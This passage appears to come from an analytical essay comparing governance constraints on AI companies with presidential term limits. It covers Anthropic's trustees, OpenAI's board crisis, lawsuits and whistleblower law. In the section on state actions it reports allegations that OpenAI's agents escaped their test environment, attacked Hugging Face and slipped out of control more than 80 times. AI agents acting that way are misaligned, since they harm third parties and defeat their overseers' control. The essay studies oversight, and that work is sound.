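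The trustees were also slow to use their power over the board. According to AI Lab Watch, they could elect three of the five directors from November 2024, but at that point they had chosen only one, Jay Kreps. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. The third, Chris Liddell, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, about 15 months after the trustees gained the right to elect a third director. By then the board was growing to seven seats, so they needed a fourth director for a majority. They gained that majority when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

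That majority lasted a few months at most, because Kreps resigned in May 2026. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The seat was still empty on October 7, and it is unclear whether the trustees have filled it since. The filing describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorized seats, which can be true even when one is empty, so anyone relying on the trustees' majority should count the directors on the company's current list.

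The trustees can fairly defend the delay. Few people understand AI, have time for the work and are free of financial conflicts, and a hasty choice could do more harm than a vacancy. The trustees also had no deadline for filling a seat, which is the flaw in the design. While a seat was empty, the board was split three to three and the chief executive broke ties, so the vacancy helped the person whose power the seat was meant to limit, as an unfilled post did in Congo.

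Unlike Kabila's delay, this one came from the trustees, and Anthropic's executives are not known to have encouraged it. It still mattered, because Anthropic was preparing the founders' new share while the seat was empty, and a company can benefit as much from a lapse by its overseers as from a delay it causes itself.

Two clauses would fix most of this. The first would set a deadline of perhaps 90 days for filling a seat, after which someone outside the company, such as a retired judge named in advance, would make a temporary appointment. The second would apply while one of the trust's seats is empty, letting the trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote and barring the chief executive from breaking ties. Managers would then have good reason to help find candidates quickly.

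### Overseers without the means to oversee

A company can also fill every oversight seat but give the members too little staff, information or equipment to do their work. This delays the constraint, which exists on paper but does not bind until somebody has the means to apply it. Congo's electoral commission was in this position when the government said there was no money for a vote.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example in AI. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed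 people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests.

The pledge was weak even as written. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it would shrink relative to the company's total as that grew. If OpenAI had 100 units that July and doubled the total every year, the team's 20 units would fall from a fifth of the total to 2.5 percent after three years. The pledge also had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could provide very little in the first year and still say it would catch up later. A better promise would have set a percentage of current computing power, measured every quarter, with an outsider confirming the figure.

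*OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The last closed shortly before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Members of a closed team may continue its work elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI has since announced stricter reviews. But safety work spread over a dozen product groups is harder to follow, because it no longer has a team leader who can complain in public or a headcount that outsiders can ask about.

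The Foundation's safety committee depends on what these teams find. It can halt a release, but its members are part-time directors who can't test a model themselves. The agreement with California requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources. Not For Private Gain questioned in November 2025 whether a handful of part-time directors could do the job, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the committee's budget or staff size. Kolter's requests for more data before some releases are evidence that the committee examines what it receives, but they also suggest that it doesn't always receive enough at first.

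Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both from the trust's side of the board, which is a point in the committee's favor. But both have demanding careers outside AI research, so they too depend on other people's technical work. The trustees' power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports helps by giving part-time overseers advice from people who do not report to the chief executive.

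A regulator can ask either company how many people work only for the overseers, who sets their pay, whether the overseers can hire outside experts without permission, and how long they had to review the last major model before its release. These questions are easier to answer than whether a committee is truly independent, and a company with good answers has little reason to keep them secret.

The same weakness can affect a waiting period. Harrow, the invented developer, must give an outside laboratory 90 days to test each new model. It could announce the start of the 90 days, spend ten weeks negotiating a confidentiality agreement, and hand over the model on day 75. The laboratory would then have only 15 days for testing, even though Harrow had waited the full 90. The policy should start the 90 days only when the laboratory confirms in writing that it has the model and the computing power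 it asked for, and should pause the count whenever Harrow withdraws either one.

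## Checking who can enforce the constraint

Colombia's Constitutional Court let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term and then, in February 2010, stopped him from running for a third. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August. Versteeg and colleagues found no other court that had succeeded in blocking a term-limit amendment.

Both times, the judges asked whether Colombia would still have essentially the same constitution after the change. They approved the first extension because voters would still choose freely, the bodies that check the president would keep their full authority, and the president would gain no new powers. Uribe's supporters then proposed a referendum on a third term, and Congress approved it. Seven of the nine judges found procedural defects, which the organizers could perhaps have fixed. Five also held that a third term would alter the constitution so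 deeply that only a constituent assembly could adopt it. They were partly concerned about appointments, because Colombia staggers the terms of its judges, central bankers and other overseers so that no president chooses most of them, and a president in office for twelve years could have chosen most of them.

The ruling would have achieved little if Uribe had ignored it. So the next check is to find out who can enforce the constraint, and who would make the constrained party obey.

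### Niger and Burkina Faso

Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, was due to finish his second and last term in 2009. The constitution banned amending the two-term limit, so he proposed a referendum that would give him three more years while the country adopted a new constitution with no limit. The Constitutional Court advised in May that the referendum was unconstitutional and formally ruled against it in June.

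Tandja dissolved parliament, replaced the judges and began to rule by decree. The opposition boycotted the referendum he held in August, so he won a reported 90 percent of the vote. Unions and civil society groups protested, West African governments suspended Niger from their regional bloc, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. Tandja stayed in power until the army overthrew him in February 2010. The next constitution restored the two-term limit.

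Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso since a coup in 1987. He had already abolished one term limit and argued successfully that its replacement did not count his earlier terms. By 2014 he appeared to have enough votes in parliament to amend the constitution again without a referendum. But several prominent allies had left to form an opposition party, and tens of thousands of people protested. In October protesters burned the parliament building. The army then forced Compaoré to resign, and the country elected a new president in 2015.

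### Do protests work better than courts?

Versteeg and colleagues conclude that people who want to enforce term limits may do better to build a broad resistance movement than to rely on judges. Their count of failed amendments seems to support this, since protest stopped most of them.

The tally leaves out failed protests, so it can't show how often protest works. Courts tried to block an amendment only twice, in Colombia and Niger, and succeeded once. This suggests that courts seldom try, but two cases are too few to show how often they fail when they do.

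Protesters also had help from soldiers, who removed Compaoré, and in Malawi from legislators, who mattered as much as the crowds. Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, tried to abolish his term limit in 2002. He bribed politicians and banned certain public gatherings, though a judge later struck down the ban. Students, religious leaders and foreign donors opposed him, and eight members of his own party campaigned against the amendment, which fell three votes short of the two-thirds it needed. A second proposal, for just one extra term, never got out of committee. Opponents could focus on defeating the amendment because the constitution required a vote that Muluzi could lose.

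An army is a dangerous enforcer to depend on. Soldiers overthrew elected governments in Burkina Faso in 2022 and in Niger in 2023.

Public support may help explain why the Colombian court succeeded, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own. The court was widely respected, partly because any Colombian can ask a judge for quick protection of a constitutional right, but Uribe was popular too. Versteeg and colleagues mention reports that 90 percent of Colombians approved of him, although the newspaper article they cite dates from August 2008, eighteen months before the ruling. In Niger, unions and protesters supported the judges, and Tandja replaced them anyway.

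Two cases are too few to prove it, but they suggest that public support for a court is not enough to get its rulings obeyed. Compliance is probably more likely when powerful people gain from it. Some of Uribe's own allies wanted to be president, including Juan Manuel Santos, who won the election that year. In Niger, only the army was able to make Tandja comply, and it took eight months to act.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and lost

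On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six board members made the decision, without Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who held the other two seats. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, so the four did not need investors' permission. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned the same day.

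Investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. By Monday, Microsoft, the largest of them, had announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit. OpenAI's staff then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman. According to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*, the staff wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at the company.

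About 500 people had signed when City AM counted. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 out of 770 had signed by the end of Monday. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors behind the dismissal. The other three still refused to resign.

On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board. The rules had not changed since Friday, and the nonprofit's directors still had the same legal power to dismiss a chief executive. Nobody had used any of the five routes of evasion. The board had enforced its authority, but the staff and investors had refused to accept the result.

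The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, according to a company statement quoted by 9to5Mac (2024). In its summary of the findings, OpenAI added that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

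This account deserves some caution because OpenAI had already rehired Altman when the review began, and it published only a summary of the findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts may be right, since directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. But nobody knows how the staff would have reacted if the board had blocked a dangerous model and explained why. So although the crisis is strong evidence that a formal power can fail, it is weak evidence about what would happen in a dispute over safety.

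### Why the staff sided with the executive

OpenAI's staff sided with the CEO against the board entitled to constrain him, unlike the protesters in Burkina Faso, who defended a term limit against the president it constrained.

Money was one reason. Many employees held equity, and OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of it at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. The independent directors held no shares, which protected their judgment but also meant they had no money at stake in a crisis that could cost their staff a great deal.

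A threat to quit is usually weak because employees worry about leaving alone and spending months looking for another job. Microsoft removed both worries by offering to hire all of OpenAI's staff at once, under the same boss. It also had a license to OpenAI's technology, so they could expect to continue much of the same work. Without one employer willing to hire them all, the staff would have had to scatter among competitors, and the directors could have waited to see who left.

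The offer probably also inflated the number of signatures. Once most of an office has signed a letter, anyone who refuses stands out. Timur Kuran's point that people hide their opinions under social pressure applies here too, so some of the 97 percent of staff who signed may not have thought the board was wrong.

The directors made things worse by explaining so little. The dismissal united Altman's supporters, much as an amendment campaign can unite a president's opponents, while the board gave anyone inclined to defend it only one vague sentence of explanation. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had some reason for secrecy, because a chief executive who hears about a dismissal in advance can organize against it. But they could still have prepared a detailed explanation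 and chosen a successor the staff respected.

Anthropic's trustees should study this case, because the founders may be able to overrule them with the employees' help. In a dispute, most employees would probably know and like the founders but have barely met the trustees. The trustees would need to explain themselves within hours.

### Who has the right to sue

When a constraint fails inside a company, a court may still enforce it if someone has standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim), but few people do.

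| Who | What they can enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Their own votes and their right to see company records | Those without shares can't sue on the company's behalf |
| Larger shareholders of a public benefit corporation | The duty to balance profit against other interests | Almost any considered decision satisfies the duty |
| Attorneys general | A charity's purpose and assets, agreements with the state, and consumer protection law | They have limited staff and many other priorities |
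| Parties to a trust agreement | The terms of that agreement | They may be the people it constrains |
| The public | Very little | They usually have to persuade an attorney general |

Directors have less power to sue than their position suggests. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that a director who owns no stock can't sue on the company's behalf. Such a director can still vote against a plan, demand documents and resign in public.

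Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. They must also meet the ordinary requirements for suing on a company's behalf, such as having owned shares when the directors made the decision they are challenging.

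Listing therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2 percent stake was worth about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation qualifies with 26 percent, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board it would be suing. The other holders with at least 2 percent are mostly investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, which have little reason to complain that the company puts too much weight on profit. If OpenAI listed its shares, shareholders who together held $2 million of stock could bring the claim.

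At Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, they already can. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't, at least under this section, because it holds a single share, which is far less than 2 percent of the company and has no obvious market price. It would have to rely on its own rights, such as the power to elect directors, and on any contracts with the company.

The trust also needs someone to monitor the trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Both would have a motive to sue trustees who were too strict, but little reason to sue trustees who approved everything. A drafter could fix this by giving an independent charity the right to enforce the agreement and some money for lawyers.

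Members of the public can usually only ask officials to enforce a constraint. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, has repeatedly urged California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* describes one request, about OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras. The attorney general can decline such requests, even though OpenAI's charitable mission is meant to benefit all of humanity.

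### Musk's suit and the three-year limit

Elon Musk had a better claim to standing than most people because he co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

After three weeks of testimony in the Oakland trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. According to Fortune (2026), the jurors applied a three-year time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure.

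Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to the Miami Herald.

The case shows how a time limit can favor slow evasion, though OpenAI's win doesn't establish that its restructuring was lawful. OpenAI changed its structure in several steps between 2019 and 2025. Under a three-year limit, someone who objected to the first step, in March 2019, would have had to sue by March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released and long before anyone knew how much money was at stake. Anyone who waited to see where the changes were leading might lose the right to challenge the early ones.

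Attorneys general have more time; California's, for example, has ten years to bring claims over charitable assets. For other enforcers, a drafter can require the company to certify every year that the constraint is still in force and unchanged. A false certificate would be a new breach with a clear date.

### Actions by states and nonprofits

The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated their 2025 terms with OpenAI without suing. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation over the July attack on Hugging Face.

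California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping their test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

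California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

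This case is only partly about governance promises. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the 2025 agreement, so a judge could rule for the state without considering whether the Foundation's safety committee did its job. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by describing its monitoring as robust. If that argument succeeds, developers will have to be more careful about what they claim in a scaling policy, though they could still drop a promise openly, as they can under SB 53.

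Suing the Foundation would be awkward for the attorney general, because any penalty would come out of the charitable assets the attorney general is supposed to protect.

Most other recent actions concern harm to users or the public:

| Action | Main complaint | About a governance promise? | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk against OpenAI | OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission | Yes | Musk lost because he sued too late |
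| California against OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading assurances | Partly | Filed in November 2026 |
| Florida against OpenAI | False claims about ChatGPT's safety and harm to children | No | Request for outside oversight pending in November |
| Inquiry by 42 attorneys general | User safety, data and treatment of minors | No | New York issued a subpoena in June |
| Eight states against OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged users to harm themselves or others | No | Filed in October 2026 |
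| Nonprofits against five developers | Advanced AI endangers the public | No | Filed in November 2026 |

The 42-state inquiry could still produce evidence about governance, because New York's subpoena covers internal company policies as well as advertising and health data (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Separately, fifteen states demanded an account of the Hugging Face attack in August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*).

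Some of these plaintiffs want remedies that go further than anything the companies have promised. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A consumer protection case could therefore produce a constraint that is stronger than a company's own scaling policy and that the company could not edit. But a judge may be reluctant to restrict a whole line of research over a chatbot's dangerous advice.

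After Florida's request, OpenAI told reporters that it had paused training its most capable models. An incident inside the company, not the request, had prompted the pause.

The nonprofits' suit, filed on November 12, asks for the most. Public Citizen and three other groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that the threat had forced them to divert resources from planned work. They need that claim for standing, because California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. In 2023, in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna, the state's supreme court ruled that an organization can meet this test if it spends its own resources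 responding to a practice that threatens its mission. Money it spends on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

The groups may therefore get a hearing, which most of the public could not. But to win, they would have to persuade a judge to halt the work of five companies, largely on the basis of harm that has not happened yet.

None of these actions has yet produced a ruling on whether an AI developer broke a promise about its governance. But they have revealed information, such as how many times OpenAI lost control of its agents. Such information can be nearly as useful to a regulator or journalist as a verdict.

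### Employees who report and employees who organize

Employees usually learn about a breach before any regulator does, so enforcement depends heavily on whether they can safely talk about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. Someone with most of their savings in OpenAI stock would have risked losing them by speaking up. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them.

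California's SB 53 now protects some of these people, namely employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general or to managers with authority to investigate. The law counts a danger as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share them with directors every quarter.

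The protection covers a hidden safety failure better than it covers evasion. Suppose an engineer at Harrow, the invented developer, learns that executives plan to delete the 90-day wait before its main model is ready. The plan is lawful, and the model may not be catastrophically dangerous, so the engineer might have no protection for telling a reporter or even the outside laboratory. Harrow's policy could solve this by naming the laboratory and the trustees as people any employee may tell about a planned change. A publicly traded company, like Anthropic, also faces federal rules against punishing staff who report that it has misled investors.

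Employees can also act together to pressure a company, sometimes against its leaders. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The contract was small for Google, so neither executives nor employees gave up much. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, when far more money was available for military AI.

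The largest recent effort asked for much more. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but there is no public evidence that the letter persuaded him.

The signers worked for several competing companies and addressed the government, which makes sense if they believed that no developer would slow down alone. But they therefore put less pressure on any one employer than OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Those employees wanted something their board could grant quickly, and they had other jobs waiting if it refused. People who want to enforce a safety rule against a popular chief executive will rarely have either advantage, so a drafter should treat staff as a source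 of warnings and give someone else the power to act on them.

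## Choosing designs that have held

Most of the constraints described so far either failed or are too new to judge, but a few rules and institutions, some for presidents and some for companies, have restrained powerful people for decades. A drafter can borrow from both kinds after working out how each one deters evasion and why it failed where it did.

### A lawful way back to office

Many constitutions permanently bar presidents from office after one or two terms. Dixon and Landau think this can backfire in a fragile democracy, because a president who can never return has little to lose by trying to stay. They would ban only consecutive terms, as about 15 percent of presidential systems did in 2019. The president then has to leave but may run again later, without an incumbent's advantages and against rivals who have had time to build a following.

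Suppose a president has a 30 percent chance of evading the limit, and a failed attempt would end her career. Under a lifetime ban she gets nothing by leaving, so she may as well try. If leaving gave her a 40 percent chance of winning the office back later, leaving would be the better choice. A president with a 70 percent chance of evading the limit would try under either rule. So letting former presidents run again should deter presidents who are unlikely to evade the limit more than those who are likely to succeed.

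Panama fits that pattern. President Ricardo Martinelli, who had 60 percent approval, proposed an amendment allowing a second consecutive term, but his vice president opposed it. He then tried to add friendly judges to the supreme court and gave up after protests. He left office in 2014, sat out the required two terms, and planned to run in 2024. A money-laundering conviction disqualified him, and his running mate won in his place.

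The evidence against the idea is stronger than Dixon and Landau allow. They write that Brazil has seen no attempt to loosen its limit, but Cardoso's amendment allowed a second consecutive term, which the 1988 constitution had banned. Carlos Menem in Argentina, Fujimori in Peru, Chávez in Venezuela, Correa in Ecuador and Morales in Bolivia also took office under bans on consecutive terms and got rid of them. Dixon and Landau reply that the last three replaced their constitutions mainly for other reasons, and they admit that their own examples are not a proper test.

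The equivalent in a company is a rule that delays a decision instead of forbidding it permanently. An executive who can release a model after 90 days of testing has less reason to fight the rule than one who can never release it. But an executive who expects to win will fight either rule, so the waiting period also needs protection.

### Mexico's absolute ban

A president who is allowed to return after a term out of office can then remove the limit, as Porfirio Díaz did in Mexico. He seized power in 1876 after campaigning against re-election, had the constitution changed to bar consecutive terms, and handed the presidency to an ally in 1880. He returned in 1884, had the ban loosened and then abolished, and stayed until a revolution drove him out in 1911.

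The constitution of 1917 therefore barred presidents from ever returning. Congress weakened the ban in 1927 so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could run again. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. Congress restored the absolute ban in 1933, and since 1934 every president has left after a single term.

The ban is simple enough that nobody can disguise a breach, and it also had powerful defenders. One party held the presidency until 2000, and the outgoing president usually chose its next candidate. Ambitious politicians in the party could expect a turn, so they had a strong reason to stop a president who tried to stay.

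Mexico is a serious counterexample to the theory that term limits last only if presidents can return to office later, since its limit has held for about ninety years without allowing this. But the limit did not stop one party from governing for seven decades through a succession of one-term presidents. Likewise, a rule that replaced an AI company's chief executive every six years would do little for safety if each successor wanted to launch products just as fast.

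### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some drafters try to protect term limits by forbidding amendments to them. Honduras made its one-term limit unamendable and banned anyone who proposed changing it from public office for ten years. Its supreme court removed the limit anyway. El Salvador's constitution also forbade amendments to its rules on alternation in the presidency, but the legislature abolished the limit in July 2025.

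An unamendable clause makes open amendment very hard, but it leaves the other routes as easy as before and, as Dixon and Landau warn, more tempting. The Honduran clause stopped President Zelaya in 2009 by giving his opponents a legal basis for resisting him, but he was weak and might not have benefited from a change. It failed against a later president, Juan Orlando Hernández, who was stronger, had influence over the judges, and did benefit.

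### Changes that cannot help the person in office

South Korea's gentler rule allows constitutional amendments that lengthen the presidential term or permit re-election, but they cannot apply to the president in office when they are proposed. No president has served a second term since the current constitution took effect in 1988. In 2018 President Moon Jae-in proposed allowing future presidents two four-year terms. The proposal failed in the legislature. It caused no crisis like the one in Honduras, because Moon could not have served another term under it.

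The Korean rule removes the reward for evasion instead of raising the number of votes a president needs. Ecuador arrived at a similar arrangement by accident. In 2015 Correa's allies were about to abolish the term limit when street protests persuaded him to let the change take effect only after the 2017 election. Dixon and Landau think he agreed because he expected to return, perhaps before a full term had passed. His successor restored the limit before Correa could return.

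A president can still get around this design by the faithful agent route, passing a change that benefits a loyal successor and then returning to office. The president can also amend the protective rule first and then the term limit, unless the rule covers changes to itself.

In a company, "the next chief executive" may also be far off, because founders may stay for twenty years. The drafter therefore has to name the benefit that a change cannot affect, such as a model already in training or shares that staff already own.

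### Consent from several bodies

Requiring consent from several bodies makes evasion harder because a president has to win over people who can refuse. Weak rules have made it easy. Dixon and Landau cite research on fifteen successful changes to African term limits, and parliaments passed five of them under procedures much like those for ordinary laws. Burundi required approval from four-fifths of its legislature, and in 2014 Nkurunziza's amendment fell one vote short.

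Menem needed the opposition's support to change Argentina's constitution so that he could serve a second consecutive term. In return, he agreed to appoint more independent judges to the supreme court, which later refused to interpret the constitution to allow him a third. The need for the opposition's consent therefore led to a check on further extensions, even though it did not prevent the first.

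Nkurunziza then turned to the courts. Venezuela and Ecuador had a stricter procedure for fundamental changes, but courts friendly to the president let him use the easier one. If a company's charter contains two procedures, an independent party should decide which applies.

Presidents also combine an unpopular change with popular ones. In 2018 Burundi's voters cast a single yes-or-no vote on a package that lengthened presidential terms from five years to seven and ended guaranteed cabinet seats for small parties. A company can do the same by putting a weaker safety rule into the charter it needs for a stock market listing. Requiring a separate vote on any change to the safety rule would let shareholders and trustees approve the listing without accepting the weaker rule.

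### Control on paper and control in practice

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Arizona State Law Journal), Weiss (2026) asks whether mission-minded overseers and profit caps can work in AI companies. The article is a legal and economic analysis, not a statistical study. Weiss uses OpenAI and Anthropic as illustrations but does not generalize from them, because two companies are too few. The conclusions are therefore arguments about incentives that can't be proved by two examples or refuted by a single counterexample.

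Weiss accepts that formal powers matter but argues that money, computing power and key staff can matter more. For example, overseers who care only about society's interests might want to add a safety feature that would raise a product's value to society by 10 points. The company's only investor could threaten to withdraw, which would close the company, unless it launches the product at once.

| Value without the feature | Value with it | Overseers' choice without the threat | Their choice under the threat | Loss to society |
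|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Cancel the product | Cancel the product | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and launch | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and launch | Launch without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, honest overseers give in because a flawed product still does more good than no product, so the investor doesn't need a board seat or a bribe.

The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. It may be a bluff, because closing the company would also destroy the investor's own stake, and overseers with a year's cash in reserve can wait to find out. This suggests that any oversight body should also have the power to require a minimum cash reserve and to prevent the company from depending on a single supplier that could shut it down.

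Weiss also doubts that disinterested overseers will always make better decisions than founders, who know the technology best. An overseer who distrusts the founders may block a harmless product. This is a real risk, but the founders' expertise offers little reassurance if they have billions of dollars at stake in the decision. The risk is mainly a reason to give overseers their own technical staff.

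### Ways around a profit cap

A cap limits what an investor earns from shares, but many AI investors have strategic goals, such as early access to technology. According to Weiss, deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of investment in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment units, only 11 percent ranked financial returns above strategic goals.

Suppose a cloud computing company invests $1 billion in an AI startup, with its return capped at $2 billion. The startup then buys $10 billion of computing from the company, which makes a 30 percent profit margin on the sale. The company earns $3 billion that the cap doesn't cover. It also has a reason to want bigger models sooner, since they use more computing power.

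Founders and staff can also profit outside the cap. For example, an executive may own part of a supplier, or a large technology company may hire most of a startup's staff and license its technology. Weiss reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft did this with three AI startups in 2024. A drafter could count profits from these deals toward the cap, or require independent approval for each deal. Requiring approval is easier to enforce, because companies can dispute how much profit a particular contract produced.

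A cap can also discourage useful risks. Suppose a company will be worth $100 million if it launches now. If it first spends a year on a safety feature, it has an even chance of being worth $220 million or $40 million, an average of $130 million. An investor who owns half the company should support the delay, because it raises their average return from $50 million to $65 million. But if their return is capped at $50 million, the delay lowers the average to $35 million, and they should oppose it.

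The same arithmetic would discourage a capped investor from backing a reckless gamble, which is the cap's purpose. So the argument doesn't rule out profit caps, but it means that capped investors shouldn't have a vote on safety work.

### Companies that foundations control

Foundations own or control many Danish companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 percent of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but about 77 percent of the votes, and gives its income to science and humanitarian causes. The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that these companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies.

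The foundation does use its power. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half, the company's chair and six other independent directors agreed to step down over a disagreement with the foundation about how quickly to renew the board. The foundation's chair then became chair of the company. Only the foundation could have forced that change, and nobody at the company could prevent it.

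But the foundation intervened to improve the business. Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that bodies like this have lasted because their missions fit their investors' interests closely. A foundation that spends dividends on medical research is better off when the company sells more medicine. An AI safety body has to be ready to make the company sell less, and the Novo Nordisk case is little evidence that such a body would survive.

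The brewer Carlsberg is more useful as an example of how to raise money without losing control. Its founder created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery. The foundation's charter long required it to own at least 51 percent of the company. In 2007 the foundation changed the charter so that it needed only 25 percent of the shares, provided it kept 51 percent of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold about $6 billion of new shares to help pay for a large acquisition, which reduced the foundation's claim on profits but left it in control.

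### Hershey's trustees and the asset lock

Milton Hershey left his chocolate fortune in trust for a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust had more than half its money in the Hershey Company and controlled about 77 percent of the company's votes. Its trustees decided to sell. This was sensible by ordinary investment standards, because a fall in Hershey's share price could have hurt the school badly.

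Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop the trustees, arguing that a sale would harm the town of Hershey. A judge blocked the sale that September, and the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. The state then passed a law requiring trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before giving up control, and the trust still controls the company.

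As attorney general, Fisher had authority over charities, the planned sale was public, and a judge could act before it closed. He was also running for governor, and the town's residents could vote, unlike the schoolchildren the trust existed to help. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that stopping the sale cost the trust about $850 million. Fisher kept control where it was, but arguably at the children's expense.

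Britain uses a narrower device, the "asset lock" on community interest companies, a legal form for businesses that serve a community. Such a company may not transfer property for less than its full value, except to another asset-locked body or for the community's benefit. If it closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts and repays any shareholders' capital goes to an asset-locked body. Dividends may not exceed 35 percent of the profits available for distribution. A public regulator can remove directors, and the company cannot convert into an ordinary one.

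Much like South Korea's rule, the lock removes the reward for taking control, because insiders who take over the company cannot legally pocket its assets. The government has loosened the dividend rules twice since 2005 to help these companies attract investors, while keeping the lock. But most of the companies are small, and few raise much money by selling shares.

An asset lock also protects the value of a company's assets without restricting what the company does. A company with an asset lock can still sell its main business at a fair price, and an AI laboratory with one could still release a dangerous model. California's requirement that OpenAI's nonprofit receive fair value for its old claim had the same limit.

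### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

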